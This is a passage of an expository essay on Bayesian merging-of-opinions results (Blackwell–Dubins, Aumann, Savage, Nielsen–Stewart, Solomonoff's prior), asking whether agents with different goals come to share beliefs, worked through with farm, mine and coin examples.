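# Do agents with different goals come to the same beliefs? Merging-of-opinions and agreement theorems and their limits

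## The question: can different goals produce different beliefs?

A Bayesian agent holds probabilities, updates them by conditioning on what it observes, and acts to maximise expected utility, where utility is a numerical representation of what the agent wants. Two families of theorems concern the conditions under which such agents come to agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) proved that when people start from different probabilities and watch the same data, their forecasts converge as data accumulate, so long as neither person treats as impossible what the other thinks possible. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains this result. Robert Aumann (1976) proved that if people start from the same probabilities but have different private information, their probabilities for an event are equal once those probabilities are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone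 knows that everyone knows them, and so on). *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022) derives Aumann's result in a few lines.

Neither theorem involves utility, so the people in them could want anything. This suggests that different goals alone cannot make two reasoners' beliefs differ very much, or at least not for long. Whether that is right matters for one account of objectivity. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) describes the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti's view that "objective" means only agreement among subjective opinions. On this view, people begin with different priors, the evidence brings them together, and nobody needs a further notion of objective probability. If different goals could keep people's opinions apart permanently, objectivity in this sense would exist only among people with similar goals.

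The question is whether two agents can have a preference-driven divergence, which is a lasting difference between their beliefs that would disappear if they had the same goals. Many disagreements are not of this kind. Two people who disagree because they have read different newspapers would still disagree if their goals were the same.

### A farm and a mine

Two agents, A and B, differ only in how much they value farming. Each day they choose between a farm and a mine. The mine yields ore each day with a fixed probability, either 0.2 (a poor mine) or 0.8 (a rich one). Neither agent knows which, and both assign probability one half to each value. A day at the mine is worth 1 to either agent if it yields ore and 0 if it doesn't. A day on the farm is worth 0.6 to A and 0.1 to B, and they learn nothing about the mine on days they farm.

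An agent's prior is its probabilities before it takes given data into account, and its posterior is its probabilities afterwards. A and B each begin with a prior of 0.5 that the mine is rich. Suppose one of them digs for a day and finds ore. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales so that the results sum to one:

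P(rich | ore) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

A barren first day would have lowered the same agent's probability to 0.2, and one day of each kind, in either order, would bring it back to 0.5.

The figures of 0.6 and 0.1 for a day's farming are utilities, which is also what "goals" and "preferences" mean in this setting. The scale and zero point of these numbers are arbitrary. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, point out that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive constant and adding another constant does not change its choices.

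A policy is a rule for choosing an action after each history of actions and observations, such as "dig until two barren days come in a row, then farm for good". Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008) calls a one-step policy a strategy. Its example is a patient who decides in advance which diet to follow and which insurance to buy after each possible result of a blood test.

An agent's world model is its probabilities for what it would observe, given each course of action it could take. A initially assigns probability 0.5 to finding ore on its first day at the mine, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 to finding ore on a second day if it found ore on the first. These forecasts are conditional on going to the mine, so A has them even if it never leaves the farm. Two agents can therefore agree about everything that will happen to them and still have different world models, because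 they disagree about what would happen if they acted differently.

Comparing world models only makes sense when the agents have a shared ontology, meaning that both describe the world with the same set of possible observations and actions. A and B share the actions "farm" and "mine", and the observations "ore" and "no ore" at the mine. If B instead recorded the colour of the rock and had no category for ore, the two would have no common event to assign probabilities to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) uses "ontology" more broadly, to mean a whole model built on a fixed alphabet of output symbols and a fixed alphabet of sensor symbols. The model includes hidden states, a matrix of transition probabilities for each action, and a matrix that links states to sensor readings. Two such models can have the same alphabets but different hidden states. Shared alphabets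 are enough for comparing forecasts, since two agents can model what lies underground differently and still make the same predictions about ore.

The remaining term, total variation distance, measures how far apart two sets of forecasts are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other. The distance depends a good deal on which events are included. If one person is sure that the mine is rich and another is sure that it is poor, the distance between their forecasts for tomorrow's digging is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. For the entire future it is 1, because the first person gives probability one, and the second probability zero, to the event that ore turns up on more than half of all days in the long run.

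### Why goals seem irrelevant

The classic case for keeping belief and desire separate comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, summarise the ingredients: a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts, which are functions that assign a consequence to every state, and a preference ranking over the acts. For example, a bet on a horse race is an act that assigns a payout (the consequence) to each possible winner (the state).

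Savage placed seven conditions on the ranking, and Pawitan and Lee call the third and fourth the "key pillars" of the separation between belief and value. The third requires that the ranking of consequences not depend on the state in which they occur, so someone who prefers $100 to nothing prefers it whichever horse wins. The fourth requires that the choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize, so someone who would rather have $100 riding on Horse B than on Horse A must still favour B when the prize is $200. If a larger prize could switch the bettor to A, the choice of horse would not show which horse the bettor thought more likely to win.

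Savage then proved that a person's preferences satisfy all seven conditions if and only if there is a unique probability P over states, and a bounded utility function U over consequences, such that the person ranks each act f by its expected utility. With finitely many states, expected utility is the sum, over states s, of P(s) × U(f(s)). With infinitely many, which Savage's conditions require, it is an integral. Belief (P) and desire (U) are separate factors, and either can change while the other stays the same.

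Schmeidler and Wakker describe a market vendor deciding whether to order 50 portions of ice cream, which will make $50 in good weather and lose $50 in bad. The vendor orders if p × U($50) + (1 − p) × U(−$50) exceeds U($0), where p is the probability of good weather. A vendor who weighs the gain and loss equally orders whenever p is above one half. A poorer vendor, who minds the loss twice as much as he would enjoy the gain, orders only when p is above two thirds. If both put the chance of good weather at 0.6, the first orders and the poorer one does not, even though they agree about the weather.

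New information leaves this separation in place. In Karni's summary of the Bayesian approach, information changes people's choices by changing their beliefs, not their tastes. The calculation for the mine used only probabilities, not the value that A or B places on ore or farming. So two agents with the same prior who condition on the same data have the same posterior, whatever they want. This holds even when the data include the agent's own actions. If an agent chooses its action by looking only at the history so far, then, given that history, the probability that it decides to dig is the same whether the mine is rich or poor. This probability therefore cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule, and B can learn from A's logbook without considering why A went to the mine on those particular days.

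A serious objection to Savage's derivation is that his conditions alone do not make P unique. Karni observes that P is unique only if the utility of a consequence is the same in every state, which is a convention that Savage's conditions do not imply. Suppose we multiply each state's probability by γ(s), where γ is any positive, bounded function of the states, rescale so that the probabilities sum to one, and divide the utility of every consequence in that state by γ(s). The ranking of acts does not change. For instance, suppose the vendor thinks good and bad weather equally likely and values money the same in both. If we triple the weight on good weather, so that the probabilities become 3/4 and 1/4, and divide all good-weather utilities by three, each product of probability and utility is half what it was, so the vendor makes the same orders. Someone who sees only the orders cannot tell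 whether the vendor has the original beliefs and values, or thinks good weather more likely and values money less when the weather is good. The assumption of state-independent utility is also not always plausible. Schmeidler and Wakker mention the value of family income, which may depend on whether the head of the family is alive.

This matters for anyone who wants to infer beliefs from behaviour, because a difference in tastes can look like a difference in beliefs, and vice versa. *Notes to Decision Theory*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that the probabilities in Savage's theorem need not be the agent's actual beliefs, although inference to the best explanation favours taking them that way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* finds that an AI system's behaviour similarly narrows down its beliefs without fully determining them. Karni's remedy is to study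 a richer set of choices, in which people plan for each observation they might receive and can take bets whose payoffs offset an outcome's direct effect on their welfare. From these choices he recovers a unique prior and unique posteriors.

The objection limits what an observer can infer about an agent's probabilities, but it does not affect the argument about updating. An agent that has probabilities and conditions on what it sees does not use its utilities to do so. To conclude from this that goals make no difference to belief, we must also assume that the agents have the same data, can actually carry out the updating, and attach the same meaning to whatever they hear from each other.

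### Where goals can still get in

People often believe what suits them. If an agent raises its probability that a mine is rich because it wants the mine to be rich, its goals change its beliefs directly. The theorems don't apply to such an agent, because it isn't conditioning and so isn't Bayesian. The interesting cases are those in which every agent reasons as well as it can in the circumstances.

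One way goals can affect beliefs is through the data an agent collects. Suppose that A farms for a hundred days while B digs for a hundred. B will be almost certain which kind of mine it is, and A's probability will still be exactly one half, though both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Karni notes that in his theory information has no value in itself, only where the agent can use it to choose differently. How much an agent will give up for a day's evidence therefore depends on what it wants. Here, to get a day's evidence about the mine, A must give up a day's farming worth 0.6, and B must give up one worth 0.1. Whether A has reason to do this, and whether its ignorance can last forever, has to be calculated. But if B shares its records, A's posterior immediately moves to B's, since the two started from the same prior.

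Goals can also affect beliefs by influencing which model a limited agent keeps, even when agents see the same things. Savage's framework requires a decision-maker to rank every conceivable act. Schmeidler and Wakker describe a toy problem with three available acts, each of which leads to one of two consequences. It has eight states and four consequences in all, and so 4⁸ = 65,536 conceivable acts to rank. Any real agent has to leave things out. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys obstacles to formalising good reasoning for agents that are part of their own environment, including the need to rely on models that fit inside the world they model. An agent will tend to leave out whatever it would lose least by getting wrong, and that depends on its goals. For example, A and B might walk the same ground every day and see the same things, but each have room in memory for only one running count. A,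 who lives by the harvest, counts days of rain, and B counts days of ore. After a year, A can forecast rain sharply but ore only vaguely, and B the reverse, although both have seen identical data.

Agents also learn from each other's reports, and what they report depends on what they want. Suppose the mine has room for only one of the two agents, and A reports that it dug for a day and found nothing. If B is sure that A is honest, the report is as strong as the evidence B would get by digging for a day and finding nothing, and B's probability that the mine is rich falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If B thinks A would have given the same report whatever it had found, in order to keep the mine to itself, the report is equally probable under both hypotheses, and Bayes' rule leaves B's probability at 0.5. B conditions correctly in both cases, so what it should believe about the mine after hearing the report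 depends on what it believes about A's goals.

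## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem: same data, different priors

If two agents see the same data, take in all of it and don't rely on anyone's reports, their goals cannot affect their beliefs in any of these ways. Only different priors can then keep their beliefs apart. Blackwell and Dubins found a condition under which the effect of different priors fades as the agents see more data.

### What the theorem states

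Two agents, P and Q, watch the same endless sequence of observations x₁, x₂, x₃, …, such as the daily results at a mine or the tosses of a coin. Each has probabilities for the whole sequence, which we also call P and Q. After n observations, each agent conditions on them and has a forecast of everything still to come. Let dₙ be the total variation distance between the two forecasts. This distance takes every future event into account, from "heads on the next toss" to "heads on more than half of all tosses in the long run". The agents' opinions merge if dₙ goes to zero as n grows.

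The condition is absolute continuity. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if every event E with P(E) = 0 also has Q(E) = 0. In other words, P thinks possible whatever Q thinks possible. The theorem is:

If Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability one.

Blackwell and Dubins also require P to have well-defined forecasts after each history, a condition that always holds for coin tosses and sequences of real numbers.

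The events in the definition include some that no finite number of observations can settle. If one agent is sure the mine is rich and another is sure it is poor, both consider every finite run of good and barren days possible. But each rules out the long-run share of good days that the other expects, so absolute continuity fails. Neither agent ever changes its mind, and dₙ stays at 1.

The theorem assumes only that Q ≪ P, and it concludes only that Q gives merging probability 1. Suppose P thinks that a coin's probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior, while Q has a uniform prior from 0 to ½. Then Q ≪ P, because Q never gives an event more than twice the probability that P gives it. Q's posterior is always what P's would be if P also learned that the coin favours tails, and dₙ equals P's current probability that the coin favours heads. If the coin favours tails,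 P gradually learns this and dₙ goes to 0. If it favours heads, P gradually learns that but Q cannot, and dₙ goes to 1. At the outset, therefore, Q is certain that they will come to agree, while P gives this a probability of only one half. If P ≪ Q also holds, the two are mutually absolutely continuous, and both agents are certain from the start that their opinions will merge.

Q can also stand for the process that produces the data. The theorem is then a result about learning. Forecasts based on P merge with the true probabilities if P gives positive probability to every event whose true probability is positive. An agent that gives probability one half to each kind of mine meets this condition, because it never gives an event less than half its true probability.

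### The likelihood-ratio proof

The standard proof follows a single number, the likelihood ratio:

Zₙ = Q(x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ).

This is the prior probability of the observations so far under Q, divided by their prior probability under P. Suppose the mine yields ore on 80% of days if it is rich and 20% if it is poor, and the prior probability that it is rich is 0.5 under P and 0.9 under Q. The probability of ore on the first day is then 0.5 under P and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 under Q. So Z₁ is 0.74/0.5 = 1.48 if there is ore and 0.26/0.5 = 0.52 if there isn't.

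P thinks these two results equally likely, so P's expectation of Z₁ is 1, the same as Z₀. Every day, P's expected value for tomorrow's ratio is today's ratio. A process with this property is a martingale, and the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never falls below zero converges, with probability one, to a finite limit, here called Z∞. At the mine, Z∞ is the ratio of the two priors for the true hypothesis, which is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the mine is rich and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it is poor.

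The proof first uses absolute continuity here. If Q ≪ P, then Z∞ converts P's probabilities into Q's for every event E, however far in the future. Q(E) is the expectation of Z∞ under P, with Z∞ set to zero on sequences outside E. Zₙ is therefore the expectation of Z∞ under P given the first n observations. For example, after a day of ore, P's probability that the mine is rich is 0.8, and 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.48, as before.

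From then on, the probability that Q gives to any particular future is Z∞/Zₙ times the probability that P gives it. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the expected amount by which this kind of ratio departs from 1, which leads to the key formula:

dₙ = E_P[ |Z∞ − Zₙ| given x₁, …, xₙ ] / (2Zₙ),

where E_P is the expectation under P's probabilities. After one day of ore the numerator is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.512, so d₁ = 0.512/2.96 ≈ 0.17. This is also the gap between the agents' probabilities that the mine is rich, which are now 0.80 and 0.97.

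It remains to show that the numerator goes to zero and the denominator does not. The denominator converges to 2Z∞. The Q-probability that Z∞ = 0 is the P-expectation of Z∞ over the sequences where Z∞ = 0, which is zero. So the denominator has a positive limit with Q-probability one. The P-probability of a positive limit can be less than one, which is why the theorem guarantees merging only with Q-probability one. For the agents with uniform priors, Z∞ is 2 if the coin favours tails. If it favours heads, Z∞ is 0 and the agents never agree.

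The numerator takes more care. Even if Zₙ gets close to Z∞ on every sequence, P's *expected* gap could stay large, because P might give small probabilities to futures in which Z∞ is enormous. The proof therefore splits Z∞ into the part up to some large number M and the excess over M. The gap for the first part never exceeds M, so its expected value goes to zero along with the gap itself. In the limit, the excess adds at most twice its own value, which is zero once M is large enough because Z∞ is finite.

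The agents need not get steadily closer. If the first day at the mine is barren, P's probability that it is rich falls to 0.20 but Q's only to 0.69, and the distance between their forecasts rises from 0.40 to 0.49. QuantEcon constructs a case with five possible outcomes in which both agents expect the first observation to move them further apart. The distance starts at 0.20, and after one observation Q expects it to be 0.23 and P expects it to be 0.30.

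### The betting proof

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, call the original proof elegant but unintuitive, and offer another that needs nothing more advanced than a law of large numbers. They suppose that Q gives positive probability to the two opinions failing to merge, and derive a contradiction. If the opinions fail to merge, then for some fixed ε > 0, there are infinitely many times at which P and Q give some future event probabilities that differ by more than ε. They show that at each of these times we can choose an event for which a finite number of further observations will settle whether it happens.

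Each time this happens, the agents bet on the event. If P gives it probability p and Q gives it probability q, then Q pays P (2 − p − q)/(p − q) if the event happens and −(p + q)/(p − q) if it doesn't, where a negative payment means that P pays Q. With these stakes, each agent expects to gain exactly 1. For example, suppose P thinks a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 and Q thinks the probability is 0.6. Then P pays Q 9 if it lands heads, and Q pays P 11 if it lands tails. P expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = 1, and Q expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = 1.

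The agents wait for each bet to pay out before they make the next, so the results are uncorrelated. Since no payment is larger than 2/ε, a law of large numbers also applies. P is certain that, if the bets go on for ever, P will win an average of 1 per bet, while Q is certain that P will lose an average of 1 per bet. So Q gives positive probability to the bets going on for ever with P losing an average of 1 per bet, but P gives this probability zero, which contradicts Q ≪ P.

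Miller and Sanchirico think their proof makes the theorem less compelling. The proof shows that agents who disagree forever must disagree about what is possible, so assuming absolute continuity comes close to assuming the conclusion. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the assumption is essentially necessary for merging, so it is also hard to avoid.

Vladimir Vovk has used betting to state a version of the theorem that does not need the assumption. In *Convergence of opinions* (2023), he describes two forecasters who agree about everything except two events. Each gives one of the events a probability of one in a million and the other a probability of zero, but they disagree about which is which. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply to them, even though they disagree about so little. In *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023), Vovk adds a third player,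 Sceptic, who bets play money against each forecaster separately, at that forecaster's own odds, and may never go into debt. Whenever the forecasts are far apart, Sceptic bets against each forecaster mainly on the outcomes that the other thinks more likely, and sets the stakes so that the product of the two fortunes grows by at least a fixed factor however the bets turn out. So either the forecasts converge, or Sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, which Vovk takes to discredit that forecaster.

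### A coin and two priors

QuantEcon's main example has two agents with very different priors for the probability p that a coin lands heads. The sceptic's prior density is 8(1 − p)⁷, which makes the chance of heads on the first toss 1/9. The optimist's is 8p⁷, which makes it 8/9. These are the Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1) distributions. If an agent starts with a Beta(a, b) prior and sees k heads in n tosses, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the probability of heads on the next toss is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Both agents' priors have positive density at every p between 0 and 1, so they are mutually absolutely continuous.

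QuantEcon simulated 600 tosses of a coin with p = 0.65, and 386 of them (about 64.3%) came up heads. The sceptic's probability of heads on the next toss was then 387/609 ≈ 0.635, and the optimist's was 394/609 ≈ 0.647. The gap had shrunk from 7/9 to 7/609, or about 0.01. Over the same 600 tosses, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future fell from 0.99 to 0.23.

The second distance is so much larger because some events in the distant future depend very sensitively on p. Each agent expects the long-run share of heads to equal p, so the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is the same as the distance between their posteriors for p. After 600 tosses, each posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and their centres are 0.0115 apart, which is more than half a standard deviation. The optimist therefore gives a probability of about 0.62 that the long-run share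 of heads is above 0.641, while the sceptic gives about 0.38.

The two distances also shrink at different speeds. The gap between the next-toss forecasts is 7/(n + 9), so ten times as many tosses make it about ten times smaller. The humps also narrow, but only in proportion to 1/√n, and the distance over the whole future is roughly 5.85/√n for this coin, so making that distance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many tosses. QuantEcon calculates that the whole-future distance averages 0.255 after 500 tosses and 0.058 after 10,000.

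### How far ahead agents need to agree

Kalai and Lehrer (1994), in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*, distinguish merging from weak merging, a less demanding kind of convergence. Opinions merge weakly if, for every fixed number k, the distance between the agents' forecasts of the next k observations goes to zero. They studied this because of work on how players in infinite games and people in changing economies reach an equilibrium.

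Opinions that merge also merge weakly, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose a third person knows that the coin has p = 0.65 exactly. The optimist's forecasts for the next toss, or the next thousand tosses, converge to hers. But she is certain that the long-run share of heads will be exactly 0.65, while the optimist, whose prior is spread smoothly over all values of p, always gives that exact value probability zero. The distance between their forecasts of the whole future is therefore always 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses, merges weakly with every coin, but that no forecaster can merge with every coin in the full sense.

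QuantEcon has another example, in which two agents make a series of noisy measurements. P expects every reading to average zero, and Q expects the m-th reading to average 2/√m. After 100 readings, the distance between their forecasts of the next one is about 0.08, and it keeps falling towards zero. But the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is always 1, because the differences still to come add up to unlimited evidence for one agent or the other. If Q instead expects the m-th reading to average 2/m, the differences shrink fast enough for the opinions to merge, and after 100 readings the distance over the whole future is also about 0.08.

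Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, weaken the requirement further with almost weak merging, in which the distance between short-range forecasts only has to go to zero on average over time. For example, one agent might be certain that a light will be on every day, while another agrees except that on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on it gives the light a 50% chance of being on. If the light is always on, their forecasts differ by one half infinitely often, so they do not merge weakly. But those days become so rare that the average difference goes to zero.

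An agent that discounts the future needs only weak merging. Suppose its daily reward is between 0 and 1, and it gives each day 0.9 times the weight of the day before. Rewards after the first 44 days then carry less than 1% of the total weight. If two such agents' forecasts for those 44 days are within a distance of 0.01, the values they expect from the same stream of rewards differ by at most about 2% of the largest possible value, even if they disagree completely about what happens afterwards. An agent that cares about the distant future as much as the near future may need full merging. After the 600 tosses above, a ticket that pays $100 if the long-run share of heads exceeds 0.641 has an expected payoff of about $62 for the optimist and $38 for the sceptic, even though they nearly agree about the next toss.

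### Speed, truth and impossible sequences

The theorem gives no general rate of convergence. Q's expectation of dₙ is half of P's expectation of |Z∞ − Zₙ|, so the speed depends on how quickly the likelihood ratio converges, which varies with the priors. QuantEcon ran 80 simulations in which the coin's p came from the sceptic's own prior. The distance was below 0.30 in 14% of them after 500 tosses and in 68% after 2,000. The slowest cases were coins with p below 0.004, where the optimist's prior density is almost zero. Vovk writes that, as far as he knows, every result about forecasts of the whole future is asymptotic, whereas some results about the next observation hold for finite amounts of data.

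Stronger assumptions can limit how many mistakes an agent makes, even if they don't determine when it makes them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* includes the case of an agent whose prior gives positive probability, say 1/1,000, to a true theory that predicts every observation with certainty. Whenever the agent's best guess is wrong, it had given the actual observation a probability of at most one half, so the probability it has given to all the data so far falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below 1/1,000, so the agent can make at most nine mistakes.

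Agents whose opinions merge can still be wrong. Suppose the coin is rigged to alternate strictly between heads and tails. The sceptic and the optimist are both certain that the tosses are independent, and their posteriors depend only on the number of heads. They come to agree that the chance of heads on the next toss is about one half, and they never improve on that forecast, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict each toss perfectly.

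The theorem also does not cover the simulation with p = 0.65. Both agents gave probability zero to a long-run share of heads of exactly 0.65, and a result that holds with probability one under their priors may fail in cases to which they gave probability zero. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why their opinions merge anyway. In a simple model like this one, with enough data, each agent's posterior for p is close to a normal distribution centred on the observed share of heads, with variance p(1 − p)/n, whichever of the two priors it began with. Since both posteriors approach the same normal distribution, they approach each other.

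### Where goals could enter

Neither proof uses the agents' utilities. The betting proof uses bets only to compare probabilities, so neither agent has to want the money. Different goals can keep the agents' beliefs from merging only by affecting their priors or their data.

An agent's prior might reflect what it wants. Suppose a mine is poor, but someone who badly wants it to be rich starts with probability 0.99 that it is. Each barren day divides the odds of a rich mine by four, and each day of ore multiplies them by four. After two days of ore and eight barren days, the odds have gone from 99 to 1 in favour to about 41 to 1 against, a probability of roughly 0.02. An agent that started at 0.5 would be at 0.0002, and the gap between them keeps shrinking as they keep watching the mine. A wish could permanently prevent agreement only if it led the agent to rule out something the other agent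 thinks possible. For the mine, this means a prior of exactly 0 or 1. Ruling out something the other agent thinks possible can happen much more easily with richer sets of hypotheses.

Goals can also affect what data each agent sees, as when A farms while B digs. If A reads B's records, their forecasts of the mine's output will merge as B keeps digging, whatever priors between 0 and 1 they started from. If they don't share what they find, they have no common sequence of observations, and the theorem does not apply.

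## Which priors are close enough to merge

Two agents can share all their data and still never agree. Suppose one is certain that a coin is fair, and the other is certain it lands heads with probability 0.51. No toss changes either agent's mind, so their forecasts for the next toss always differ by 0.01. The distance between their forecasts grows with the number of tosses, from about 0.08 for the next 100 to about 0.68 for the next 10,000. For the whole future it is 1, as it was for the agents who were sure of different kinds of mine.

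Miller and Sanchirico use a pair of coins like this to show how strong a condition absolute continuity is. If Q ≪ P, then whenever P assigns probability 1 to a running statistic converging to a particular value, Q must too. The statistic could be the share of heads, the share of heads on prime-numbered tosses, or anything else calculated from the sequence. The condition fails if Q assigns a lower probability to even one of these limits.

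### Why an open mind is not enough

Absolute continuity excludes roughly only dogmatists when there are finitely many possible outcomes, but it excludes more than that when sequences are infinite. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible results, and an agent that gives each of them the same probability rules nothing out. Miller and Sanchirico point out that equal probabilities do not have this effect for infinite sequences. An agent that treats all sequences of n tosses as equally likely, for every n, is certain that the coin is fair and the tosses independent, so even after a million heads in a row it gives heads a probability of one half on the next toss.

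A better choice of prior can't solve the problem, because every prior has to give probability zero to almost all possibilities. For each number r between 0 and 1, there is an event that the long-run share of heads is r. No two of these events can happen together, so at most ten can have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most 100 can have a probability of 0.01 or more, and so on. The events with positive probability therefore fit on a numbered list, possibly an endless one, but there are too many numbers between 0 and 1 for any such list. Nielsen and Stewart note in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that when the space of possibilities is this large, no prior has every other prior absolutely continuous with respect to it. They conclude that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity. Every agent has to give some possibilities probability zero, so we can hardly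 call an agent irrational for doing so.

We also can't tell whether two priors are compatible by asking the agents about the question that interests us. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, adapted here to the mine, one agent is certain that the mine is rich and another is certain that it is poor. A ticket wins a prize if a fair coin lands heads and the mine is rich, or if the coin lands tails and the mine is poor. Both agents think the ticket has a one-half chance of winning. Once the coin lands heads, the first agent is certain that the ticket wins and the second is certain that it loses, and no further digging will bring them back into agreement.

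Priors chosen at random need not be compatible. A prior over infinite sequences is equivalent to an endless table of probabilities for the next observation after each finite history. Bayes' rule converts between the two, but it doesn't require the entries for different histories to resemble each other. Suppose we fill in two agents' tables for a coin by drawing each probability of heads independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The gap between the agents' probabilities of heads on the next toss then averages one third, whether it is the first toss or the millionth.

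Miller and Sanchirico described this idea informally, and *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) proves a formal version. If we draw two priors at random, under a very unrestrictive definition of "at random", the probability that they have any chance of merging even weakly is zero, so failure to merge is generic. With probability one, each agent is certain of something that the other thinks impossible.

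We learn less about actual people from the theorem. In the random tables above, the entries after 900 heads in 1,000 tosses are no more favourable to heads than the entries after 100 heads. Most people would expect a coin with 900 heads to land heads again, and a random draw of this kind almost never produces an agent who reasons that way. The 1997 paper concludes that a theory of learning needs substantive assumptions about what people believe, ideally drawn from experiments, and that conditions that merely look like technicalities are not enough.

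### Sharing a list of hypotheses

One such assumption is that the agents share a countable list of hypotheses and give each one positive probability. Each agent then gives an event probability zero exactly when every hypothesis does. So the agents agree on which events have probability zero, however differently they weight the hypotheses, and by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem both are certain that their opinions will merge.

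Miller and Sanchirico answer that this moves the problem into the choice of list. Suppose two agents' lists contain every coin whose probability of heads is a ratio of whole numbers. A third person is certain that the probability is 1/√2 (about 0.707), which is not such a ratio, so she expects a long-run share of heads that the other two consider impossible. To avoid this, all three would have to settle on the same countable list, out of uncountably many, before the first toss. In Miller and Sanchirico's view, so much initial agreement "accomplishes most of the learning by itself".

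The objection is weaker in simple settings. Miller and Sanchirico accept that absolute continuity is reasonable when everyone agrees that the observations are independent and that a few unknown numbers describe the process. Two people who disagree only about a coin's bias can use smooth priors that cover every bias, as the sceptic and the optimist did, and need no list. Even the agents who consider only fractions will merge weakly with the third person, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to 0.707.

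For richer subjects, the philosopher John Earman suggested that shared decisions about what to give zero probability might help define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that its members would then have compatible priors by definition. We would still need evidence that any actual group of scientists is a community in this sense.

### Partly compatible priors

Two agents may also agree about most of what is possible and disagree about the rest. Nielsen and Stewart study this case by requiring absolute continuity for events that a finite number of observations can settle, but not for events that depend on the whole infinite sequence. This requirement ensures that Q can condition on anything P might see.

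Any prior P then splits into two parts:

P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ.

Here Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, while Pˢ gives probability 1 to some event to which Q gives probability 0. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how compatible P is with Q. Under Nielsen and Stewart's consensus-or-polarisation law, P gives probability δ to the two opinions merging and probability 1 − δ to their polarising, where polarising means that the distance between their forecasts goes to 1.

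Suppose a mine might also be middling, with ore on half of all days. P gives probability 0.7 to a poor mine, 0.2 to a rich one and 0.1 to a middling one, while Q divides all its probability between poor and rich. Then δ is 0.9. Under P, the two priors merge with probability 0.9 and end up as far apart as possible with probability 0.1. P gives no probability to the distance settling at a value in between, such as 0.6, or moving up and down forever. Q gives probability 1 to merging, as did the agent who ruled out coins that favour heads.

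The proof treats P as a mixture of two parts, Pᵃ and Pˢ. With probability δ the data come from Pᵃ, and the opinions merge by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Otherwise the data come from Pˢ. An agent with prior P eventually learns this and becomes nearly certain of an event that has probability zero under Q. An agent with prior Q continues to give that event probability zero, because conditioning never raises a probability of zero.

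Nielsen and Stewart think their law shows that the classic theorem is something of an artefact of a strong assumption. This seems a little harsh. If δ is 0.99, P still assigns agreement a probability of 0.99, so a small incompatibility creates only a small risk of permanent disagreement, as measured by P. The law also shows how large that risk becomes when priors have little in common.

### A mixture over every computable hypothesis

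If the trouble lies in choosing a list, one response is to list everything that a computer could calculate. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so the list is countable. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior of this kind in 1964. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents it, we feed random bits to a universal computer, one that can run any program, and ask how likely its output is to begin with the observations x:

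M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Short programs contribute most, so M favours simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones.

M dominates every computable probability distribution. One prior dominates another if there is a constant c > 0 such that it gives every finite run of observations at least c times the probability that the other does. For M, c is smaller for distributions that take longer programs to describe. Dominance is stronger than absolute continuity. The sceptic and the optimist with the coin have mutually absolutely continuous priors, but the sceptic gives ten tails in a row a probability of 0.44 and the optimist gives it about 1 in 44,000. The ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer, so the optimist's prior does not dominate the sceptic's. M is not quite a probability distribution, because some programs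 stop producing output, but an agent that rescales it to make proper forecasts will have opinions that merge with the true probabilities whenever those are computable.

But no program can calculate these forecasts. Given any forecaster that a program can run, a second program can run it and always output whichever observation the forecaster gives the lower probability. A computable hypothesis gives the resulting sequence probability one. The forecaster gives each observation in the sequence a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first n observations a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. No constant c can make up for this as n grows, so a forecaster that dominates every computable hypothesis can't be computable. A program can produce estimates that converge to M's forecasts, but it can't calculate at any stage how far off they are.

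### Predicting an agent as complex as oneself

An agent that uses the universal mixture may be unable to predict another agent that also uses it, because the mixture contains only computable hypotheses and the other agent's behaviour may not be computable.

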